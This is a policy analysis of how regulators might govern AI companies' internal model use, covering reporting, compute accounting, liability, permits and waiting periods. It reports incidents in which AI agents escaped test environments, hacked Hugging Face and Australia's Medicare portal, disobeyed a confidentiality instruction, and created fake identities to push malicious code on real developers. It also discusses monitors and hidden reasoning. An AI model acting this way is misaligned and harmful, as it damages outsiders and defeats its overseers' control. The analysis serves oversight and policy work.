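In Europe, they expect regulators to see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. The detailed report on a model's abilities is due only when the developer places the model on the market. If Pistillo is right that building a model into an in-house system counts as placing it on the market, regulators could argue that they are entitled to the detailed report at that point. The dispute about Recital 97 therefore affects what regulators can learn and whom they can fine.

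Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to define the boundary. A rule could depend on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Alternatively, the duties could begin once the total computing power a company uses to run a model passes a set limit. The limit would be easier to verify, but it could cover a harmless model, and a company with a dangerous agent could do a lot of damage while staying below any practical limit. It would therefore work best as a backstop for companies that don't report what their systems do.

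### Tests that reached other companies

During an OpenAI test of hacking skills, agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into a Hugging Face database between 11 and 13 July 2026. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the test involved versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without their guardrails and a more capable pre-release model. OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, says an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

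METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had therefore failed to keep the agents apart, as well as to keep them inside the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

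On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. OpenAI's agents had escaped from an environment meant to contain them, whereas Anthropic's disclosure points to human error in setting up the tests, a difference that hardly matters to the organisations affected.

All these breaches happened during evaluations, so they are weak evidence about how often agents cause trouble in ordinary work. A hacking test gives an agent an unusual task and often deliberately removes safeguards. Engineers who use a coding agent every day usually don't want either. But daily use involves far more hours and often gives agents access to the company's real systems.

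Another OpenAI incident was closer to everyday use. Transformer reports that an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep benchmark results private, gained internet access and posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and then let staff use it again. One employee called it a "well loved system" and said withdrawing it had slowed internal work. OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

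The difference between testing and everyday use also matters in law. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts testing before a system goes into service, so a developer could argue that the Act didn't apply to an escape during such a test. But staff may already have been using the model for other work, and Kwon and Casper read the Code of Practice as requiring developers to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the European regulators.

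For an agent, it would be safer to base the testing exemption on whether the agent can reach outside systems. A test could remain exempt if it ran on machines with no route to outside networks and someone outside the team running it had checked the isolation. Once the agent could reach outside systems, the duties for internal use would apply, whatever the company called the work.

### What remains physical

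Even when a system has no clear boundary in law or on the network, it depends on equipment in a particular building. An agent that acts on another company's servers normally runs on its developer's chips, where its weights are, so the developer can stop it by cutting the connection or shutting down the machines. This would no longer be enough if the agent had copied its weights to somebody else's computer, which Transformer describes as a more extreme possibility.

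In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for regulating chips because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones and a lot of electricity, which makes a large data centre hard to hide. Suppliers can also refuse to sell chips, and parts of the chip supply chain are even narrower than the nuclear one. Each item controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

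Sastry and colleagues compare making an AI model to enriching uranium. Miners and processors turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into fuel or, with more enrichment, material for a bomb. Similarly, factories make chips, which developers use to train models of greater or lesser ability. They concede that the comparison is inexact, because chips do the processing and aren't the material being processed. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is more like the enrichment plant.

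Nuclear inspectors track both the plant and the enriched uranium it produces, whereas inspectors of internal AI use could reliably count only the equivalent of the plant.

Knowing the size of the plant is still useful. Nuclear experts use "breakout time" for the shortest time in which a country could produce enough enriched uranium for one weapon. A rough equivalent for AI is the time a company would need to reach the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. If 100,000 chips need about 29 days, 10,000 chips need about 290 days. An inspector who found 10,000 chips could reasonably conclude that the company wasn't about to finish a training run of that size unless it had more chips elsewhere.

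Chips could also help officials work out whom to ask. Many developers rent computing power, so their internal models may run in a building that belongs to someone else. The building is then a poor guide to where the company ends, but its owner gives officials a second source of information. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring both cloud companies and AI developers to report large training runs, and setting up an international register of chips. Officials could compare the two sets of reports and question a developer whose figures didn't match its supplier's.

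### What a chip count leaves out

The same chips can train a model, run coding agents and answer customers' questions on the same day, and someone walking through the data centre would see no difference. An inspector has to examine the work the chips are doing to find out which model is running and for what purpose. Sastry and colleagues think current methods of doing this are probably too intrusive for countries to accept from one another. Even an inspection that only counted chips might reveal other secrets. A national regulator is in a better position because it can order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over records and can promise to keep them confidential.

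Running a model also takes much less computing power than training it. Suppose eight chips can run one copy of a large model, and each copy can serve 50 agents at once. The 1,200 agents in METR's investigation would then have needed 24 copies and 192 chips, or about 0.2% of a data centre with 100,000 chips. Counting the data centre's chips would not have drawn attention to the agents.

Sastry and colleagues accept that better software will make the count less informative over time, and they see control of chips mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences. Strict rules in one country could also encourage companies to move their computing to another.

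A regulator could learn more from the hardware by accounting for computing time the way nuclear inspectors account for material. Unlike a file, an hour on a chip can't be copied. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the developer's logs and recorded idle time account for only 70 million, the missing 2 million are enough to keep about 2,800 chips busy all month, and an inspector could ask what those chips were doing. This could expose a secret training run or a large group of undeclared agents.

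It would not have exposed the Hugging Face attack. On the same assumptions, 192 chips running for three days would use about 14,000 chip-hours, or 0.02% of the month's total, which could easily disappear in ordinary recording errors. Even perfect logs might have listed the work correctly as a hacking test. Someone would have had to watch the network connections to see that the agents had left the test.

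## Who bears the risk, and what say or compensation do they have?

People who run a website or a software project usually can't tell that an AI company's agent is about to reach their systems during an internal test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compares such accidents to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Other industries also endanger people before a product goes on sale, but they can often identify the people at risk, and the law gives those people a choice, a warning or a hearing.

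### What people at risk get in other industries

Volunteers in drug trials have the most control. US rules require researchers to explain the foreseeable risks and get each person's consent, and volunteers can leave at any time without penalty. If the risk is more than minimal, researchers must also explain whether injured volunteers can get treatment or compensation, though federal rules don't require them to offer either. Workers who handle a new research chemical are warned about its health risks but have no say in whether the experiment goes ahead.

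The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, has guidelines on genetic engineering that give a laboratory's neighbors representatives on a biosafety committee. The committee must have at least five members, including two who have no other tie to the institution and who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. But the institution chooses these two, and the other members can outvote them.

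Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a nuclear licence may affect can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a hearing. The Commission has long presumed that people within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor qualify. To get a hearing, they must also raise a specific legal or technical objection, and the Commission can still grant the licence afterwards.

### Which of these could work for strangers?

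Medical researchers testing a treatment for cardiac arrest can't identify their patients in advance, and the patients can't consent during the emergency. In narrow circumstances, US rules allow an emergency trial without individual consent if the researchers first consult the communities the patients will come from and publish the plans and risks. The researchers must also tell the patient or the family about the trial as soon as they can.

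The treatment must also offer the patient some prospect of direct benefit. A company's test offers no such prospect to the owner of a website that its agent breaks into, so AI developers couldn't claim the same exemption, but they could copy the procedure. Before giving a new model open access to the internet, a developer could publish what the model will be allowed to do and consult people who run systems it might damage, such as hospital networks and open-source software. One or two of these people could also sit on the board that approves internal use.

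Hearings are harder to adapt to internal AI use because the people an agent could harm don't all live within a 50-mile radius. Anyone with a computer on the internet could claim an interest. Many US states have an official who represents household customers when a utility asks to raise its prices, and a similar advocate could argue for the public when a developer seeks permission for risky internal use.

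Individual consent can work for hacking tests. Security firms get written permission before they try to break into a client's network, and a developer could confine its agents to systems whose owners have agreed. Asking every owner would be impractical for ordinary research, in which an agent may need to read thousands of websites. A site's access restrictions are then the best available evidence of what its owner permits, but they help only if the agent respects them.

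### The Medicare breach

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, has a website where researchers look up aggregate statistics. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released in November. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into the Medicare website and retrieved public and non-public files.

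OpenAI reported that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

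OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August, during a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face incident. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The breach had gone unnoticed for about 54 days, and OpenAI then knew about it for about 30 days before the website's owner did.

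The notice went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, 89 days after the breach. The government found no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), but other attackers could have found the flaw at any point in those 89 days. If OpenAI had notified the agency as soon as it discovered the breach, and the agency had responded as quickly as it did in September, the portal would have been offline about a month earlier. Prompt notice can therefore protect people even when nobody could have warned them in advance.

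Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying people. He now thinks it is better to notify them with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

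Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

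OpenAI apologised to Australians and promised to set up a local task force to help prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Australians had no say in the test, and their government has little leverage over a company that trains its models abroad. Some Australian security agencies want developers to train models in Australia, partly to gain "access and influence".

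### A software maintainer with no link to the test

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a hacking challenge, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI had not developed the models, so this was not internal use. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

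In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two real developers, who had no connection with the exercise, for part of it. When challenged, the agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The maintainer refused the code.

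AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. A volunteer who had never heard of the government test was in effect its last safeguard.

AISI handled the aftermath much faster than OpenAI did in Australia. It stopped the runs within about an hour of the alarm on 28 July and worked with GitHub to notify the users involved before publishing its report on 4 August. It had the advantage of noticing the activity while it was still happening. A rule that covered only developers would have required none of this from AISI, so duties to strangers should apply to whoever runs the agent. The developer should have a separate duty to warn testers about known dangers.

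### Could either victim sue?

To win a negligence case, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly, and caused a kind of loss that the law compensates, but does not have to prove intent. In the Medicare case, carelessness may be the easiest of these to prove. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales argued that OpenAI could simply have disconnected the computer from the internet. That would have defeated the purpose of a test of web research, but OpenAI could have tried narrower restrictions or monitored the agent's connections as it worked.

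Claimants depend heavily on the developer to prove what caused their harm. In its email, OpenAI identified the agent and described what it had done, which Services Australia might otherwise never have learned. A company that said nothing would be much harder to sue. Cause would be even harder to prove if an internal model put a flaw into its successor and the successor harmed somebody a year later, because the claimant would have to trace the harm back through training records that only the developer holds.

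The type of loss is another obstacle. Services Australia could cite staff time and the cost of replacing an old portal, but courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. A patient has even less to claim if nobody saw their records, and a US federal court would probably dismiss the case for lack of standing, which requires a concrete injury. The maintainer's lost time and possible distress would rarely be enough.

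If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged users' computers, those users would have had a stronger claim, but it would have been less clear whom to sue. AISI chose the open internet connection and switched off the filters, and it accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, but Anthropic trained the model. Each could have blamed the other, and the users would first have had to discover that the code came from a test.

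In many American states, someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes, meaning they must pay even if they took every reasonable precaution. Under an influential modern statement of the rule, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care and is not in common use.

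A claimant could argue that running an unreleased model without safeguards is uncommon, even though using AI agents is common. A developer could answer that proper isolation makes the danger small, so the activity is not abnormally dangerous. The outcome may depend on whether a court believes developers can reliably contain their agents. But a claim over the Medicare breach would probably fail before the court reached that question, because the breach caused no physical harm. The claim would also face a problem in Australian law, since the High Court absorbed a similar rule about escapes of dangerous things into negligence in 1994.

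Computer-misuse law fits the facts better, because it makes unauthorised access itself unlawful. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets some victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the break-in. A server's owner could therefore sue even if the intruder damaged nothing. But the access has to be intentional.

Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the required intent or knowledge. Hattie expects this to be very difficult when the agent does something they neither directed nor foresaw. A company that has already found break-ins by its agents would struggle to call the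 next one unforeseeable, but expecting that an agent may break in somewhere is different from intending a particular break-in.

Nobody has tested this in the Medicare case. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also states that the agent broke no current law, but Hattie said he couldn't tell whether anyone had committed an offence.

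A government review has since suggested a "failure to prevent" offence (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would commit the offence if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Liability would therefore depend on the company's precautions rather than its intent. As described, the offence covers developers, so it might not cover a tester in AISI's position. A criminal fine also normally goes to the state, not the victim, unless the law also provides for compensation.

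### How reactor insurance works

The United States has dealt with some of these problems for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the operator of a large power reactor buy as much liability insurance as private insurers offer, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, this second layer adds around $15 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at roughly the total of both layers. If damages exceeded the cap, Congress would decide what further help to give.

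For a serious enough accident, the operators also give up some of their legal defences, including the argument that they were not at fault. Claimants still have to prove that the accident caused their injury. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers quickly paid living expenses to families who had left the area. But about 2,000 people who later sued over illnesses lost because they couldn't show that they had received enough radiation to have caused them.

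Non-profit universities that run research reactors don't have to buy the insurance required of power reactors. Instead, the federal government covers claims between $250,000 and about $500 million. That may be reasonable for a small teaching reactor, but a similar arrangement for AI would have taxpayers insuring the private research of very large companies, so the power-reactor scheme is a better starting point.

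An AI scheme would have to make cover compulsory from the start of internal use, since a developer that never released a model could otherwise avoid it. It would also have to pay for financial losses, such as the cost of cleaning up after a break-in, because most victims so far have suffered no physical harm. Investigators with access to the developer's logs would have to establish the cause, and somebody would have to set the price of cover.

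An insurer breaks even on a single possible accident when the yearly premium equals the accident's yearly probability multiplied by its cost. For a $15 billion accident, that premium is $1.5 million if the probability is 1 in 10,000 and $150 million if it is 1 in 100. Nobody has the data to choose between those figures for a frontier developer.

Reported incident rates differ widely. Anthropic reported that nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) affected real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). OpenAI has reviewed "billions" of runs and notified a little over 100 organisations, which suggests roughly one affected organisation per tens of millions of runs. The first rate comes from a hacking test with filters off and the second from many kinds of work, so an insurer would need to price each kind of use separately,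 perhaps per hour that an agent spends with internet access. Neither rate is much help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because all these incidents were fairly small.

Pooling would also be harder. If six developers had to raise $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion, about 16 times what one reactor contributes. Several developers might also have losses at the same time, because their models could share the same weakness. A pool would still give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. A liability cap needs more caution, because it makes the risk easier to insure by leaving the worst losses to victims or taxpayers.

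### Reactors and pathogens threaten distant strangers too

One objection is that the comparison flatters the older industries. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, the fallout spread across Europe. People in Sweden and Wales had no more say than Australians had in OpenAI's test, and the Soviet government didn't warn them. In 2004 researchers at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS, the infection spread to other people, and one researcher's mother died. A pandemic that started this way could kill far more people than any AI incident has harmed so far.

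Other hazardous research also puts outsiders at risk, but fields differ in how unevenly the danger is spread and how likely the victims are to notice it. The risk from a reactor is usually greatest nearby, so officials can plan evacuations and decide whom to consult first. An AI agent in California can reach a server in Canberra as easily as one across the street. Pathogens are more like AI, since an infected traveller can carry a disease almost anywhere.

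Outsiders can also detect physical hazards more easily than harm from an AI test. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the Chernobyl fallout with their own instruments two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had admitted anything. Doctors could recognise SARS and trace hundreds of contacts. The Medicare portal, by contrast, kept working, and its owner learned of the breach only because OpenAI chose to write to it. People outside an AI test therefore depend more on the developer's honesty, which strengthens the case for a legal duty to tell them.

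### The case for releasing models sooner

The public also has an interest in getting access to new models. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, warns that safety checks which delay only the release can widen the gap between insiders and the public. Staff keep using the new model to build a more capable one while everyone else is left with older models.

The essay is mainly about the danger that an AI system, or a small group of people controlling one, could seize power. It argues that an internal model doing AI research shapes its successor's goals, and that it may be too late to correct those goals by the time anyone considers releasing the successor. Meanwhile, the public has less chance to understand what AI can do, outside researchers have worse models to study, and a few people at one company hold more power. The essay also argues that giving access only to selected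 partners would lose most of the benefits of a full release.

The essay accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse by criminals in the short term, though the longer-term effect is less clear because defenders also need time with new models. Release also helps rival developers speed up their own research, which the essay considers plausibly the biggest drawback. It tentatively advises delaying release only if the developer also slows down internal use and development.

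The essay also raises the concern that liability would delay releases without affecting internal use, which "doesn't cause direct harm". The Medicare breach, which happened at about the same time, is a minor counterexample. Liability could extend to internal use if victims had a practical way to claim, but a scheme that paid out only for harm from released models would give developers a reason to delay releases while continuing to use the models internally.

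In a footnote, the essay suggests that developers should release models that can automate most AI research before using them for that research. This would let the public find faults before a model helped to build its successor. It would also expose everyone to those faults at once, including maintainers who have to judge code from strangers. Early release makes more sense if the main danger is a flawed model training the next one, and less if it is criminals using the model for attacks or weapons. Either way, access to a model doesn't compensate someone whose systems it has damaged.

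## Can a developer be made to get approval or wait before using its own model?

A permit makes a developer accept limits before its staff start using a model, whereas compensation reaches victims only after an agent has harmed them. No American state requires a permit for internal AI use. As Transformer explains, the state laws make developers describe how they manage the risks of internal use but set no minimum standard for managing them.

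### What would a permit for internal use contain?

A permit for test-marketing a new chemical fixes the purpose of the trial, the maximum quantity, the number of people exposed and the duration. Each of these has a rough equivalent for an AI model:

| Older permit | Permit for internal AI use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tasks that staff may give the model | Fixing bugs in existing software |
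| Quantity | Computing power for running the model | 160 chips |
| Number of people exposed | Number of agents and what they can reach | 1,000 agents with no internet access |
| Duration | Expiry date | 90 days |

The number of people exposed is the hardest to translate to internal AI use because a developer can't count the strangers its agents might harm. It can instead count the agents and limit the connections through which they could reach anyone.

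The chip limit in the example assumes, as before, eight chips for every 50 agents. An inspector who found 320 chips running the model would have good reason to ask questions. The permit should still limit the number of agents separately, because better software could let the same chips run twice as many.

Limits on what a model is used for are difficult to enforce because "research" covers almost anything that happens in an AI company. Access rights are easier to check. If a permit doesn't cover work on the next model, the agents' accounts shouldn't be able to open that model's training code.

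In 2024 an international group of scientists suggested that no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has settled what makes such approval meaningful. A permit with specific numbers at least gives the approver something definite to accept or refuse, but the approval means little if a manager signs 50 permits a day without reading them.

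### Should the licence cover the model or the company?

Licensing every model separately would keep officials very busy. Anthropic finished training three models in about four months, or one every 40 days. If each review took 90 days, officials would be reviewing two or three models from Anthropic alone at any time, even if they ignored intermediate checkpoints.

Licensing the whole company would be quicker. Officials could examine its security, monitoring and emergency plans once, then inspect them regularly. But the company could then give its staff a much more dangerous model without anyone outside looking at it.

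The pathogen rules combine the two approaches. The government registers an institution only for particular organisms, activities and places, and the institution needs an amendment before it adds another. Similarly, an AI company could hold a general licence but need an amendment for a much more capable model or riskier permissions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes five principles for a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and independent tests after which the government could block an unsafe model.

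Some activities can go ahead after a waiting period unless officials object. An American company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration and may begin after 30 days if the agency doesn't object. Until 2016, manufacturers of new chemicals could likewise start production 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency if it took no action. Now the agency must reach a decision first. A waiting period gives officials time to review the risks, but if permission is automatic at the end, an overworked agency can let something dangerous through by doing nothing.

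### How the ten-day hold would work

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes a waiting period for internal AI use. A legislature would set the length, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90.

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint on 1 March and files its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor the same day. The auditor can't reconstruct the model from the hash, so filing it doesn't create another copy to steal. Until 11 March, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. They have to wait until 18 March to use a checkpoint from 8 March for other work.

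Training can continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking training too, but thought developers would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate in the meantime, so the next model could be a bigger jump in capability.

The rule would cover a whole family of models once any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This is a good baseline because a developer couldn't avoid the rule by making many small improvements, which would add up until one checkpoint met the threshold. Models below a minimum level of ability would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

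In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. For example, the developer might have just trained a patched model that could counter a model already causing damage. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or cancel the exception.

Filing a hash shows when a set of weights existed, but not what staff did with it afterwards. Checking that would require an outside verifier to compare the filed hashes with the weights running on the company's servers. The wait also gives developers a reason to put off fixing flaws. If they fix one on day nine, the corrected weights have a new hash and, on a strict reading, a new ten-day wait. A regulator could shorten the second wait for small safety fixes, provided testers compared the two versions.

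### Is ten days long enough to test a model?

Ten days is much longer than the 24-hour review that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, but short by the standards of outside testing. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes two documents from 2025 on how long such testing should take. The EU's Code of Practice says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most test methods and serious risks. AEF-1, a standard for evaluations, says the same period is often necessary for substantially new systems. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them actively testing it.

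Twenty business days are four weeks, while ten calendar days include only six to eight business days. Automated tests can run over a weekend, but people still have to interpret strange results.

annawang suggests longer waits for later models because some problems take time to appear, such as those involving groups of agents, memory or very long tasks. OpenAI has described models that may act on their own for days or even weeks. A ten-day test can't include a three-week task from start to finish.

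More testing time doesn't guarantee that testers will find a model's problems, since the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged when staff were using it. In a footnote, *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that internal use may help a developer judge a model's goals, but prefers that the model first do work less risky than AI research. A hold could therefore end in stages, with a small group of staff using the model on isolated machines before anyone gives it access to the training code.

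### Rules that affect only AI research

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a narrower restriction at Anthropic, which will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the abilities of future models. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the promise in full. The promise applies only to research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so staff could use a new model on its first day to repair the billing system or study AI safety, whereas annawang's rule would allow only safety testing. Anthropic's version is less restrictive, but someone has to decide what a piece of research is aimed at. That can be unclear, since code that makes experiments run faster helps safety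 researchers and the people building the next model equally.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests a much longer lag in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, though they could presumably still use newer ones for other work. The main aim is to slow the feedback from one model to the next, so the lag would apply even to a model that passed every safety test.

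"Finished training" is a weak point because developers often keep training old models. A company could add months of reinforcement learning to a nine-month-old model and still call the result old. Requiring a hash of the exact weights to be on file for nine months would help, because any further training would produce a new hash with a new date.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let companies do internal research only with models that the public can also use. Between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on the company's version of the Epoch index. Brinton's rule would remove that gap for AI research and is easy to check. But it gives a developer a strong reason to release a model early, and it would prevent the developer from using a model such as Mythos Preview for research while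 keeping it away from criminals.

### How much would a wait cost?

Evaluators often describe a model's ability by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months, or about 122 days. If a company always waits d days, the newest model it has can handle tasks longer than the model in use can, by a factor of:

2^(d/122)

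| Wait | Factor | Task length for the model in use if the newest can handle 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.06 | 9.4 hours |
| 14 days | 1.08 | 9.2 hours |
| 60 days | 1.41 | 7.1 hours |
| 90 days | 1.67 | 6.0 hours |
| 274 days (nine months) | 4.7 | 2.1 hours |

A ten-day wait is cheap on this measure, and a nine-month wait is a different kind of policy altogether.

The calculation assumes steady progress, a new model ready every day, and a trend that continues at the same speed despite the wait. But models arrive in jumps, so a short wait sets the company back only in the days after a big improvement. The calculation also assumes that the company would otherwise use each model immediately. A company that already tests for ten days would not be delayed by a ten-day rule. The result also depends on the doubling time. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues)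 gives seven months for software development, which would reduce the factor for a 90-day wait from 1.67 to 1.34.

A factor of 1.67 also doesn't mean that research takes 1.67 times as long, because people still do much of the work and an older model can do many of the same jobs. By the earlier estimate, losing all the extra help from AI would make Anthropic about 40% slower, and a 90-day lag would remove only part of that help.

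Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods before internal use would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

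Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and 126 days is about a third of a year. The forecasting model depends on speculative assumptions about how AI will speed up research, so its exact figures don't deserve much trust, though the reasoning behind them is more convincing. Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who wants AI development to stop, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from the dangerous ones. Waiting 14 days for each generation would still add only 84 days.

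These criticisms apply more strongly to a hold meant to slow AI than to one meant to allow testing. Two extra weeks can be enough to notice that a model attacks the system monitoring it, even if they barely change when superintelligence arrives.

### Why one company pays more by waiting alone

If one of two equally advanced companies waits 90 days and the other doesn't, the first works with a model that can handle tasks only 60% as long as its rival's (1 divided by 1.67). If both wait, each loses some research speed by working with an older model, but neither gains on the other. This removes the competitive loss, which is more likely than the lost speed to stop a company from waiting voluntarily.

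A company that uses AI for most of its research would lose more under a common rule than a company that relies mainly on people. But a common rule comes closer than voluntary action to meeting Fist and colleagues' criterion that AI policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage the more cautious developers.

thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a July 2026 letter signed by 1,224 people at frontier companies. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They didn't ask for a slowdown at that point. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a more urgent letter in September, which called on developers to immediately negotiate a common framework with independent verification. But competitors who agree to slow down together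 may face antitrust problems, and a company could leave a voluntary agreement when it became expensive.

An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. They learn from American models' answers, published techniques and leaked secrets, so slower American progress would leave them less to learn from. The article concludes that restricting computing power or the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This is one analyst's estimate, but it weakens the common assumption that China would keep its present speed and overtake the United States.

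### How a safety case covers a hazard that no list names

In a safety case, the developer starts with a claim, such as "using this model to write code will not cause serious harm", divides it into smaller claims and provides evidence for each one. If the model turns out to have a new and dangerous skill, the original claim is in doubt, and the developer has to repair the argument or stop using the model. If officials relied on a list of dangerous things instead, a skill they hadn't thought of would be allowed.

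Some safety arguments don't depend on naming the hazard. If a developer claims that its agents have no route to the internet, that covers hacking, fraud and any other harm they might do through an outside connection. By contrast, a developer that claims a model can't hack has to know what to test for. Sabotage of the company's own code would still need a separate argument, because it doesn't require an outside connection.

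Apollo Research's work at OpenAI gives an example of how claims fit together. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models secretly work against the company:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind it.

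The claims about tests and internal use depend heavily on the claim about detection. If a model can hide its reasoning, a year without an alarm is weak evidence that it never attempted anything harmful.

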